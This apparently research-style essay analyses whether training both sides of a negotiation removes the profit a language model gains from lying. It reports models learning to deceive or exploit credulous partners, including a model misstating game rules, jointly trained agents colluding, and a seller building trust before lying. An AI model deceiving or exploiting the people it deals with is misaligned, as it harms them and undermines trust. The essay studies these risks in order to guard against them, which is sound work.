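# Does self-play make lying unprofitable? Equilibrium, credulous partners and the training of language models

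## Partners, credulity and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers apply it to language models that negotiate and sell, and they often score the outcome of the conversation, such as how good the contract was or whether a judge thought the model achieved its goal.

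A reward of that kind can favour lying. When the other party believes whatever it hears, a false statement may get the speaker a better result than a true one, and training will then reinforce the false statement. One proposed remedy is to train the other party as well, until it no longer falls for anything and misleading it should no longer benefit the speaker. The idea comes from programs that learned poker and similar games by playing against themselves. Judging the proposal requires a little game theory, much of which economists developed with job applicants and financial analysts in mind.

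### Training on how a conversation ends

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Gemma 4 to act as sellers. Each negotiation concerns a contract of seven to ten terms. The seller and a buyer take turns for at most twelve rounds, and neither can see how much the other cares about each term. If they reach a deal, a formula scores the final contract between 0 and 1 by the seller's own preferences. If they don't, the seller loses 0.3. There are also small deductions for garbled turns and for prolonging the negotiation. The seller is scored once, at the end, and the score does not depend on whether its statements were true.

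A version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses this single score to train the model. The model runs through the same scenario several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the conversations differ. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) used eight runs. The algorithm compares each conversation's score with the rest of its group, then makes the model's words from the better conversations more likely and its words from the worse ones less likely. All the seller's words in one conversation get the same credit or blame. If the seller happened to exaggerate in the conversations that went well, the update strengthens the exaggeration along with everything else the seller said in them. Over thousands of conversations, training should distinguish the exaggerations that help from those that just happened to appear in successful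 conversations.

Some set-ups replace the formula with a judge, another language model that grades the result. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), the judge awards up to 5 points for the negotiated text, and training updates the model on the dialogue that produced it. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the judge reads the whole transcript and rates from 0 to 10 how far the speaker achieved its goal. Even where such a judge can spot a lie, it grades whether the speaker got what it wanted.

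The buyer in Tabacof and Joglekar's training runs is an existing model (GPT-5.5 or the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) that does not learn. It has no reward, and the algorithm leaves its words out of the update. It is a frozen partner, meaning a partner, simulator or judge whose policy does not change while the agent trains. Freezing has a practical advantage. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a learner facing frozen partners has an ordinary single-agent problem, for which the standard single-agent algorithms are sound. This is no longer true when everyone learns at the same time. The disadvantage of freezing is that any gullibility the partner starts with remains throughout training, so the seller has the entire run to find it.

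### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to say or do in each situation. A language model's policy amounts to the probabilities it assigns to the next word after any given conversation, and training changes those probabilities. A best response is a policy that gets the most reward possible against a given partner. Training against a frozen partner is therefore an attempt, usually imperfect, to find a best response to that particular partner.

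In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. Most conversations are not zero-sum. A buyer and a seller, for example, both gain from a sensible deal but want different terms. They are in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán puts every market in this class, along with every system whose agents have separate owners.

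An equilibrium is a set of policies and beliefs in which no player can gain by changing policy alone and each player's beliefs fit how the others behave. The condition on beliefs matters whenever one side knows something the other does not. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines equilibrium for a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender uses only the messages that serve it best, given how the receiver reacts. The receiver takes only the actions that serve it best, given its beliefs, which follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender actually behaves. An equilibrium can leave everyone badly off, and a learning process may never reach one.

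A credulous partner breaks the rule about beliefs by taking messages at face value, whatever the speaker's incentives. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models investors who act on an analyst's recommendation as if it were true, and an analyst who knows this and so inflates the recommendation.

The messages here are cheap talk. Sending them does not directly reduce the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them on arrival. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter a great deal to both sides if they change what the listener does. Much of what a chatbot tells a customer is close to cheap talk, though a refund policy or a law against fraud makes it less so.

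*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker believes, without reference to the audience. Deception does depend on the audience, because it requires a message that leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Misrepresentation here means sending a message or signal that conventionally stands for something the sender knows to be false. Like lying, it can happen without deceiving anyone.

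### The used-car game

A seller has a car, which is good with probability 1/2. Only the seller knows whether the car is good. The seller says "good" or "bad", and the buyer then buys or passes. The seller gets 1 for any sale and 0 otherwise. The buyer gets 1 for buying a good car, −2 for buying a bad one, and 0 for passing.

Suppose the buyer is credulous and buys when the seller says "good" but passes when the seller says "bad". An honest seller makes a sale whenever the car is good, which is half the time, and averages 1/2 a round. The buyer gets only good cars and also averages 1/2. A seller that says "good" every time sells every car and averages 1, while the buyer averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2.

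The exploitation gain is the extra reward from misleading a given partner over telling them the truth. Here it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 a round. The buyer is one point worse off than under honest trade, twice what the seller gained, so the lie lowers their combined reward as well as shifting some of it to the seller.

Outcome-based training with this buyer would reinforce lying. In a group of conversations about the same bad car, those in which the seller said "good" score 1 and those in which it said "bad" score 0, and GRPO updates the seller using only these scores.

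Language models can be poor at protecting themselves in markets of roughly this kind. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models played experts who know what service a customer needs and customers who do not. Widespread fraud by the experts persisted over repeated rounds, apparently because the customers reacted mostly to prices. Sellers were less exploitative in the bargaining experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where models with better information than their counterpart did not use that advantage the way game-theoretic bargainers would. These results suggest, but are far from proving, that lying is often profitable and that a model may need training before it tries to profit from it.

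### When the buyer stops believing

Let p be the probability the buyer assigns to the car being good after hearing the seller. Buying is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2 on average, so the buyer needs p to be at least 2/3. Before the seller speaks, the buyer puts the probability at 1/2, so the seller's message would have to raise it to at least 2/3.

In equilibrium, no message can persuade the buyer to buy. The seller earns 1 from a sale whether the car is good or bad, so if some message led to a sale even some of the time, the seller would always send whichever message was most likely to sell the car. Every message it sent would then have to leave the buyer at least 2/3 confident that the car is good. But only half the cars are good, and correct beliefs must average out to that share, so they cannot all be 2/3 or higher.

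In Sobel's general version, cheap talk does not affect what the receiver does if every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant wants the demanding job whether or not she has the ability for it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. Game theorists call an outcome a babbling equilibrium when the talk carries no information and the listener ignores it.

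The outcome depends heavily on talk not being binding. Suppose a seller could commit in advance to say "good" about all the good cars and exactly half of the bad ones. "Good" would then mean a 2/3 chance of a good car, the buyer would be just willing to buy, and the seller would sell three cars in four. (Garrido-Merchán runs the same kind of calculation for a prosecutor who commits to a deliberately noisy investigation.) Without the commitment the scheme fails, because a seller whose "good" produces sales does better by saying it about the remaining bad cars too.

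These are the average payoffs per round:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Credulous | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always says "good" | Credulous | 1 | −1/2 |
| Always says "good" | Always passes | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is an equilibrium, and the exploitation gain there is zero because lying and telling the truth both earn 0 against a buyer who always passes. Kartik and colleagues describe the incentive to deceive as self-defeating when the receiver is fully strategic, and the used-car game is an extreme case of this.

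The seller is still not honest, though, and no equilibrium of this game has a fully honest seller. The buyer's best response to an honest seller is to buy when it says "good", and the seller's best response to that is to lie. If the seller calls every good car "good", in equilibrium it must also call at least half the bad ones "good", so that the word stays too weak for the buyer to act on. The seller goes on lying, and the buyer does not believe it. Under the definitions in Sobel's 2019 paper, this is lying without deception, because a message cannot deceive a receiver whose beliefs do not respond to it.

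Each side also gets 1/2 less than under honest trade. Scepticism spares the buyer the −1/2 it gets when credulous, but all the gains from trading good cars are lost. A penalty for lying would change this result. Whether a learning procedure such as fictitious play (repeatedly best-responding to the average of the other side's past behaviour) would reach the no-trade outcome is a separate question. Real people may also do better than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests they should.

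### Exploitation gain and exploitability

Exploitability is different from exploitation gain. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines exploitability as the adversary's payoff from a best response to a policy, minus the adversary's payoff at equilibrium. Because this definition assumes the worst possible opponent, exploitability depends only on the policy, whereas exploitation gain depends on the particular speaker and listener.

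The credulous car buyer has an exploitability of 1, since a seller can earn 1 against it and earns 0 at equilibrium. The exploitation gain from lying to the same buyer is only 1/2, because the comparison there is with honest selling, which already earned 1/2. (Caen and colleagues use "exploitation gain" for the margin over equilibrium play, which makes sense in poker. For a question about lying, the baseline has to be the truth.)

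In poker, equilibrium play can win far less from a weak opponent than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, pitted programs against each other at two-player limit Texas hold'em and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. A program named A60 lost 2,170 a hand to a counter-strategy built specifically against it, but only 93 to a program playing close to equilibrium. The counter-strategy was itself badly exploitable, and lost to every other program it met by between 305 and 701 a hand.

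Measuring exploitability exactly requires working through the whole game. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), this is infeasible for no-limit poker, which has about 10^160 decision points. Open-ended conversation is unlikely to be easier, so any exploitability figure for a language model is an estimate based on the adversaries its evaluators were able to build.

Exploitability, the measure used for poker, can also mislead when applied to sales. A seller who says "good" about every car lies about every bad one, yet its exploitability is zero, because the best any buyer can do against it is to pass, which earns the equilibrium payoff of 0. The honest seller scores worse. A buyer who trusts it earns 1/2 more than at equilibrium, and the formula counts this as a weakness in the seller, even though the seller also earns 1/2. The formula matches the ordinary meaning of "weakness"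 in a zero-sum game, where the partner's gains are always the policy's losses, but in a mixed-motive game the partner can gain without the policy losing anything.

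## The argument that training the partners removes the profit from lying

In the used-car game, lying earns the seller an extra 1/2 a round from a credulous buyer and nothing from a buyer who always passes. Co-training means training both sides of an interaction at once, each on its own reward. The hope is that it will make credulous partners sceptical, even in conversations far too complicated to solve by hand. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

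1. Outcome rewards reinforce misleading messages only if those messages pay against the partners the agent meets in training.
2. Misleading messages pay only where those partners respond wrongly to them.
3. Partners trained on their own rewards correct such errors.
4. Continued training brings both sides to equilibrium.
5. At equilibrium, no error is left to exploit.

Therefore the pressure toward misleading vanishes.

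No single source seems to state the whole argument. Its premises combine ideas from economics, game-playing programs and the safety training of language models.

### Where the premises come from

According to the first two premises, lying is profitable because particular partners make mistakes. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly find that, in sales and negotiation training, a model trained against a frozen partner learns to exploit that partner's quirks. One of their negotiators reached a deal 89.7% of the time with its training partner, but only 59.6% with a model it had not trained against.

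Those figures count deals, which need not involve lies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a deal that did. Two players each get a hand of rock, paper or scissors and then divide ten coins, which are worth more to whoever has the winning hand. A model trained with reinforcement learning misstated which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted both the claim and the proposed split. The rules of rock-paper-scissors are common knowledge, so training ought to stop a model from accepting such a claim.

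Economists have long had the idea that lies are useless in equilibrium. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains why this is so when players have opposed interests. An informative message would help the receiver choose better, which would hurt the sender, so every equilibrium is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. Crawford adds that, given enough repetition of the same game, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". But much of the lecture is about people in unfamiliar situations, who believe messages more than any equilibrium predicts.

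The corresponding hope for AI is that adversarial self-play produces robust agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain the reasoning that idealised self-play converges to an unexploitable equilibrium and that ordinary self-play tends to find the easy exploits during training. Their own attacks on Go programs count against this hope.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full argument for language models, although its subject is harmful answers. One model writes prompts as the attacker and answers them as the defender. A reward model rates each answer from −1 to 1, and the defender is trained to raise the rating while the attacker is trained to lower it. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium every answer scores at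 least 0, which counts as safe. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so if some prompt led to a lower score, the attacker would send that prompt and the defender would do better to refuse. They note that freezing either side removes the guarantee, and that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

A defender that refused every prompt would satisfy this theorem, just as a used-car buyer who turned down every car would never be cheated. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues include harmless prompts and penalise the defender for refusing them. The theorem also does not cover the attacker, which may still be trying to extract harmful answers at equilibrium.

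### A gap in the second premise

Premise 2 is that misleading messages benefit the sender only when the partner responds wrongly. A response is wrong if the partner would do better on average by responding differently to the same message. The seller who commits to calling only half the bad cars "good" is a counterexample. A buyer who buys when the seller says "good" breaks even on average, so buying is not wrong, yet the seller sells more cars than an honest one would.

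So a seller can profit from lying even when the buyer makes no mistake, provided the seller limits how often it lies. The argument holds only if the seller has no reason to limit its lies. A seller that is rewarded for each sale and doesn't consider the effect on later buyers has no such reason, and once it lies more often, buying becomes a mistake.

### Unprofitable lies and honest agents

The argument's premises support its weak conclusion, that exploitation gains go to zero, but not its strong one, that the agents become honest. When the gain is zero, lying and telling the truth earn the same reward, so an algorithm like GRPO does not favor either. A seller that learned to lie while buyers were still gullible could therefore keep lying.

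*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) models a population in which a sender announces which of two places it will attack and a receiver chooses which to defend. A successful attack is worth a > 1 at the better target and 1 at the other. Some senders always lie about their plans, some always tell the truth, and some calculate their best choice given the mix of players. Receivers vary in the same way. When enough players on both sides calculate, every type of sender averages a/(1 + a), so liars earn no more than truth-tellers. Crawford suggests that calculating players would become more common until payoffs evened out, with the other types remaining in the population.

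Some honest equilibria also produce the same outcome rewards as dishonest ones. Sobel proves that whenever cheap talk influences the receiver in equilibrium, there is another equilibrium with the same outcomes in which the sender sometimes lies.

Sceptical partners can even leave an honest sender worse off than one who exaggerates. In one experiment that Crawford describes, the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to the receiver, who then chooses one. The sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher than the true number by some amount b. A receiver who expects senders to exaggerate by b will subtract b from each report. Away from the ends of the scale, an honest report then leads the receiver to choose a number b below the truth. If the sender exaggerated by b, the receiver would choose the true number, which is closer to what the sender wants. Training against this receiver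 would therefore reinforce exaggeration, even though a receiver who had learned from exaggerating senders would be right to discount their reports.

Something outside the five premises could still favour honesty. For instance, Wang, Cai and colleagues penalise each model for drifting too far from its starting version. If that version was honest and lying no longer brought any benefit, this penalty could make the model more honest again. A small penalty for lying could do the same.

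### A partner whose reward leaves out the harm

Premise 3, that trained partners correct their errors, holds in some simple settings. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), the red players got a bonus for deceiving others about their role. The blue players took longer to learn a winning strategy against them, but eventually did as well as they did against red players without the bonus.

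Experience without training may not be enough. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three existing models in groups of five on six games over ten rounds. Models from different providers interpreted public announcements differently, which left some with lower payoffs, and the differences persisted as play went on. This doesn't contradict premise 3, since nobody was updating the models.

Training the partner helps remove the profit from lying only if the partner's reward falls when a lie harms it. Wang, Cai and colleagues train a sales agent to phone simulated customers and get permission to add them on WeChat, a messaging app. A judge scores the agent mainly on the outcome. It scores the customer on how realistic its behaviour is and how rational its decisions are, so agreeing because of a false claim doesn't directly lower the customer's score. If real customers often believe a certain false claim,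 a simulated customer who never believed it would be less realistic, so training could preserve the error. Scoring the customer on rational decisions should counteract this, and the customer did become harder to persuade during training. But it was trained to meet the judge's standard for a sensible customer, which may or may not include detecting lies.

Giving both sides the same reward worked much worse. The share of test customers who agreed at least once in three calls fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, and the agent's hallucination rate (measured by checking its claims against the information it had) rose from 8.5% to 23.9%. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute this to collusion, in which the two models learned habits that raised their shared reward without making the agent better at the task.

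A badly chosen reward can also bring exploitation gains to zero without protecting the partner. Suppose the car buyer got a reward of 1 for closing any deal. It would learn to buy every car, whatever the seller said. Lying would then gain the seller nothing, because an honest seller would also sell every car, but the buyer would still lose an average of 1/2 a round by its original payoffs.

### A partner who never learns the truth

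Even a partner whose reward is supposed to reflect its real interests can't correct an error it never discovers. People who rate an AI adviser at the end of a conversation often don't yet know how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) found that such ratings frequently misrepresent how much the advice helped, and that training on them systematically pushes the model away from what users want. It proposes simulating what the user would do next and what would result, then showing this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. *RLHS* trains the speaker on these later ratings, but a listener trained on early ratings would have the same problem. For the car buyer, the equivalent remedy would be to calculate its reward after the car has had time to break down.

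Partial information can be misleading too. In *A Theory of Deception* (2010), Ettinger and Jehiel consider players who know only how others behave on average across groups of situations. Suppose a buyer knows that "good" is true 80% of the time across all the products it hears about. It needs only 2/3, so it buys. If "good" is true only 50% of the time for used cars, the buyer loses an average of 1/2 on each car the seller calls "good", even though its information is correct.

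Finding out about every past lie does not always help either. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), people received messages over twenty periods, one of which counted for more than the others. Some senders were people who wanted the receiver to make wrong decisions, and others were machines that always told the truth. After each period, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. About a quarter of the time, the hostile senders told the truth until the important period and then lied. This earned more than the other strategies they used, according to the 2021 version of the study. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying took no special care in the important period. These were people playing a short game, and a model trained on thousands of games might learn to be careful. But its reward would have to cover the whole sequence,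 because trusting the sender was the right response in most individual periods.

Missing feedback can also make distrust last too long. A buyer that turns down a car never finds out what it was like, so unless the buyer sometimes buys as an experiment, it may keep distrusting a seller that has become honest.

### A partner who learns much more slowly

In the telesales experiment, the customer's learning rate is a tenth of the sales agent's, and the customer is updated half as often. Wang, Cai and colleagues stagger the updates because training both sides at once is unstable. When they removed both the staggering and the occasional use of older opponents, the sales agent's reward began to fall after about 25 iterations and did not recover. But a partner that learns slowly barely changes over a short stretch of training, so its errors last longer and the speaker has more time to find and exploit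 them.

A partner that learns slowly also lets a patient speaker build up trust and then exploit it. Suppose the car buyer looks at the seller's whole record and believes "good" as long as at least 2/3 of past "good" claims were true. The seller is honest for 100 rounds, then calls every car "good". The record takes another 100 rounds, on average, to fall to 2/3. By then the seller has sold about 150 cars, compared with 100 for an honest seller, and the buyer's gains and losses cancel out. This buyer learns much as fictitious play does, by responding to an average of past behaviour.

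Some games allow much larger gains against learners of this type, called mean-based learners. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) gives a game in which a player can earn at most 0 a round by committing to a strategy in advance. Against a mean-based learner, the same player can average about 1 a round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second.

Better learning rules limit the profit from lying but don't eliminate it. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study a sender who can't commit and a receiver who learns over many rounds. They consider receivers with no swap regret, meaning that across all the rounds in which the receiver took a particular action, it could not have done much better by always taking some other action instead. They prove that in the long run, a sender can't earn more from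 this receiver than it would by committing to a strategy, but it can get close to that payoff by sticking to one strategy.

In the used-car game, the commitment payoff is 3/4. A patient seller can therefore lie about slightly under half the bad cars, sell nearly three cars in four, and keep an exploitation gain of almost 1/4 from a buyer who learns well. This is the gap in premise 2 again, but here the seller does have a reason to limit its lies. The upper limit also assumes that the receiver has no private information and gets feedback after each round. The first assumption fails in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations, where the buyer has private information about how much it cares about each term.

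These strategies require planning across many rounds. Training that scores each conversation separately rewards the seller for whatever works in that conversation and gives it little reason to protect its reputation. The danger is greater when one score covers a long relationship between the same two parties. The speaker also benefits from knowing what its partner wants. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) finds that, without this knowledge, one natural way of learning to steer a mean-based learner becomes exponentially harder.

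### Evidence that would bear on equilibrium

Premise 4 is that continued training reaches equilibrium. Convergence theorems establish this for some idealised procedures, but Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *SUB-PLAY* that self-play can't guarantee it in a finite amount of training. For a real system, the most useful evidence would come from versions saved at different points in training. If training is approaching equilibrium, their exploitability should fall and stay low. If each new version beats the last but loses to much older ones, the policies may be cycling. To test lying, researchers could pair a speaker with each saved listener and compare the speaker's reward when it is free to lie with its reward when it must tell the truth.

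Researchers can test premise 5, that equilibrium leaves no error to exploit, by freezing the finished policy and training a new opponent purely to beat it. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, also use such an opponent during training, to guide the main agent in two-player Atari games. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the policy can't be exploited, because a better attacker might succeed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also look at how much training the attacker needed and whether it loses to weak players whom its victim can beat. An attacker that loses to weak players has probably found a specific flaw in its victim rather than simply being better at the game.

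A successful attack proves different things in different games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, so an attack that pushes the payoff lower shows that training did not reach equilibrium. In a mixed-motive game, a policy may be at equilibrium and still be open to attack. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, restricted their experiments to zero-sum games for this reason, noting that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games such as driving. Most sales conversations and negotiations are mixed-motive games, so a successful attack on a co-trained negotiator would not show whether premise 4 or premise 5 had failed.

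## How self-play, fictitious play and league training look for equilibrium

Premise 4 of the argument is that continued training brings both sides to equilibrium. Whether it does depends on the game and the learner's opponents. The main training procedures differ mostly in how they choose those opponents. Their guarantees are strongest for two-player zero-sum games, so they may not hold for sales and negotiation.

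### Choosing the opponents

In plain self-play, the learner plays against a copy of its current policy, and the copy changes whenever the learner does. The Go program KataGo trains this way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead and pick a move. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search picked and to predict results more accurately. If the policy became a best response to its copy, the pair would be at equilibrium, but plain self-play doesn't ensure that this happens.

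A common variation is to save versions of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and draw opponents from them. This makes it harder for the learner to forget how to beat strategies it has already met. The result it should converge to depends on how opponents are drawn. The method amounts to fictitious play if it draws evenly from all past versions, rather than only the latest few, and trains the learner each time until it has a best response to that mixture.

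George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute solutions to games. In each round, a player works out how often the other side has chosen each action so far and picks the action that would do best against those frequencies. In games with many moves, the players average whole policies instead of single actions. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that facing this average is equivalent to facing one past policy, picked at random at the start of the game and kept until the end.

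In 2016, Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced a neural version of fictitious play that avoids storing every past policy. Each player has two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the opponent's average behaviour. The other learns to imitate the player's past play, so it approximates the player's average policy and is the one to use after training.

Fictitious play gives an early, clumsy policy as much weight as a recent one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the weights by solving a smaller game. The procedure keeps a pool of policies for each side and repeats four steps:

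1. Play the policies in the two pools against each other and put the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability goes to zero if step 2 finds an equilibrium of the table and step 3 finds an exact best response. Garrido-Merchán notes that in other games, the target depends on how the developer solves the table.

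League training gives the members of the pool different roles. In AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind described in 2019, the main agents play against themselves and past members of the league, and they play more often against opponents that beat them. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters train against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members share. An exploiter doesn't need to be good at the game in general, and the developers regularly reset exploiters to an early policy so that they look for new weaknesses. In the used-car game, an exploiter would be a seller rewarded only for sales to the current main buyer. It would search for claims that this buyer still believes, and the main buyer would then have to train against sellers who make those claims.

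| Procedure | Whom the learner meets | What should reach equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | A copy of its current policy | Nothing in general |
| Past checkpoints | Saved versions of itself | Depends on how it draws them |
| Fictitious play | The average of all the opponent's past play | The average policy |
| Neural fictitious self-play | A network's approximation of that average | The imitation network, approximately |
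| PSRO | A weighted mixture of saved policies | The mixture |
| League training | Current agents, past agents and exploiters | The league as a whole, with no general theorem |

### Fictitious play in the used-car game

Suppose the buyer starts out remembering 8 claims of "good", all true. After each round it learns the car's quality, whether or not it bought the car. In the seller's record, the buyer buys after "good" and passes after "bad", so the seller's best response is to call every car "good".

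The buyer's belief that a "good" car really is good equals the share of true claims in its memory. Half the cars are good, so after n rounds this share is on average

(8 + n/2) / (8 + n).

It starts at 1, falls to 3/4 after 8 rounds, and reaches 2/3 after 16. Below 2/3 the buyer does better by passing, so sales stop. By then the seller has sold 16 cars, 8 of them bad. An honest seller would have sold only the 8 good ones, so lying has gained the seller 8 and, as before, cost the buyer twice as much.

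After that, lying and telling the truth both earn nothing. The total gain stays at 8, so the average gain per round is 8/n, which goes to zero. More generally, a buyer that remembers m true claims can be cheated for about 2m rounds and buys m bad cars. (With real dice the numbers vary. A run of good cars could start sales again for a while, but the share of true claims still tends to 1/2.)

So fictitious play makes lying unprofitable here, although the seller keeps saying "good" because it has no record of a sale after "bad".

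The result also depends on the seller being short-sighted, because in fictitious play each side treats the other's record as a fixed policy. The patient seller described earlier could keep selling to the same buyer.

After 160 rounds, the latest buyer no longer believes the seller. But 16 of the 160 past versions did, so a buyer drawn at random from them has a one in ten chance of being credulous, and lying to it still gains the seller 1/20 a round on average. A developer who wants a buyer that is hard to cheat should therefore use the latest version, although in many zero-sum games the average of past versions is safer.

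### What the theorems guarantee

In 1951, Julia Robinson proved that each side's average strategy in fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The latest policy, however, may never converge.

In matching pennies, a simple example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on this game for 20,000 rounds, and each player had chosen heads 50.25% of the time. But in any given round, each player's policy chose one side with certainty. An opponent who knew that policy in advance would win every time, so the policy was as exploitable as possible.

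Fictitious play can also converge slowly. The usual measure of convergence is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's average play. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample with ten actions per player, in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). Earlier counterexamples relied on unfavourable choices between actions tied for best, but in this game no ties occur after the first round.

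Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that there is no limit to how slow the rate can be. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), a result they checked in the proof assistant Lean. With k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and fictitious play does converge at Karlin's faster rate in some families of games, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors. Still, a guarantee of eventual convergence is little help in predicting how close a training run of fixed length will get to equilibrium.

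Some games other than zero-sum games have guarantees too. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. A game played by a team with one shared reward is an example. A seller and a buyer who disagree about bad cars have no such quantity in general, so the used-car result had to be calculated separately.

The broadest guarantee for games in general concerns external regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single fixed policy in every round, given what the others did. A learning rule has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average policies converge to equilibrium.

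In other games, no-regret learning leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one per player, in which no player could gain on average by committing in advance to a fixed action. The players' actions can be correlated, as if they were following a shared signal. In the distribution that learning produces, each combination's probability is the share of rounds in which it was played.

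Garrido-Merchán illustrates how weak the condition is with an example from rock-paper-scissors. Two players always choose the same action as each other, and they play each of the three actions a third of the time. Every round is a draw. A player who instead always played rock, or always paper, or always scissors would also average zero, so neither player has any regret. But a player about to choose rock could be sure that the other was choosing rock too, and would win by switching to paper.

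The same weakness allows profitable lies in the used-car game. Suppose the players alternate between two codes. In odd rounds the buyer buys after "good", and in even rounds it buys after "bad". The seller describes all the good cars and a random half of the bad ones with whichever word leads the buyer to buy in that round. It sells three cars in four, and the buyer breaks even.

A seller that always said "good", always said "bad" or always told the literal truth would sell only half its cars, so the seller has no regret. The buyer has none either, since always passing also earns 0 and every other fixed rule earns less. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, yet the seller earns 1/4 a round more than it would by using the selling word for good cars only. It is not an equilibrium in the sense used so far, because a seller that kept track of the code could sell every car. Learners may never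 find such an arrangement, but the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule it out. Premise 5, that equilibrium leaves no error to exploit, therefore requires the stronger kind of equilibrium, which no-regret learning guarantees only in special classes of games.

### Learning that goes round in circles

If a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response to its latest version, it plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so a developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see constant improvement, even though every version is completely exploitable.

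Smaller updates do not solve this. Garrido-Merchán simulated two players who started near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and used multiplicative weights, a no-regret rule under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its past payoff. Over 2,000 steps, their distance from equilibrium (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) rose from 0.036 to 1.202, even though their average play still converges to it. Reward is a poor warning sign of this drift because two policies that cycle together can keep tying while both become easier to beat.

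Averaging solves this problem in zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in other games even the average can fail to converge. In his example, two players, A and B, each choose 1, 2 or 3. A gets 1 for matching B. B gets 1 for choosing the number after A's, with 1 coming after 3. All other payoffs are 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number with equal probability, which earns each of them an average of 1/3 a round.

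Under fictitious play, B moves one ahead of A, A eventually catches up, and B moves ahead again. Each player responds to the other's whole history, so each run of unchanged choices lasts longer than the one before, by a factor of about 1.47. Each full cycle through the three numbers takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The share of rounds in which A has chosen any given number keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% and never settles at a third.

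Together, the players earn more while cycling than they would at equilibrium (1 compared with 2/3), because one of them wins in every round. But a developer who needed equilibrium to make deception unprofitable could not rely on this process to reach it. Learners that send messages can also cycle.

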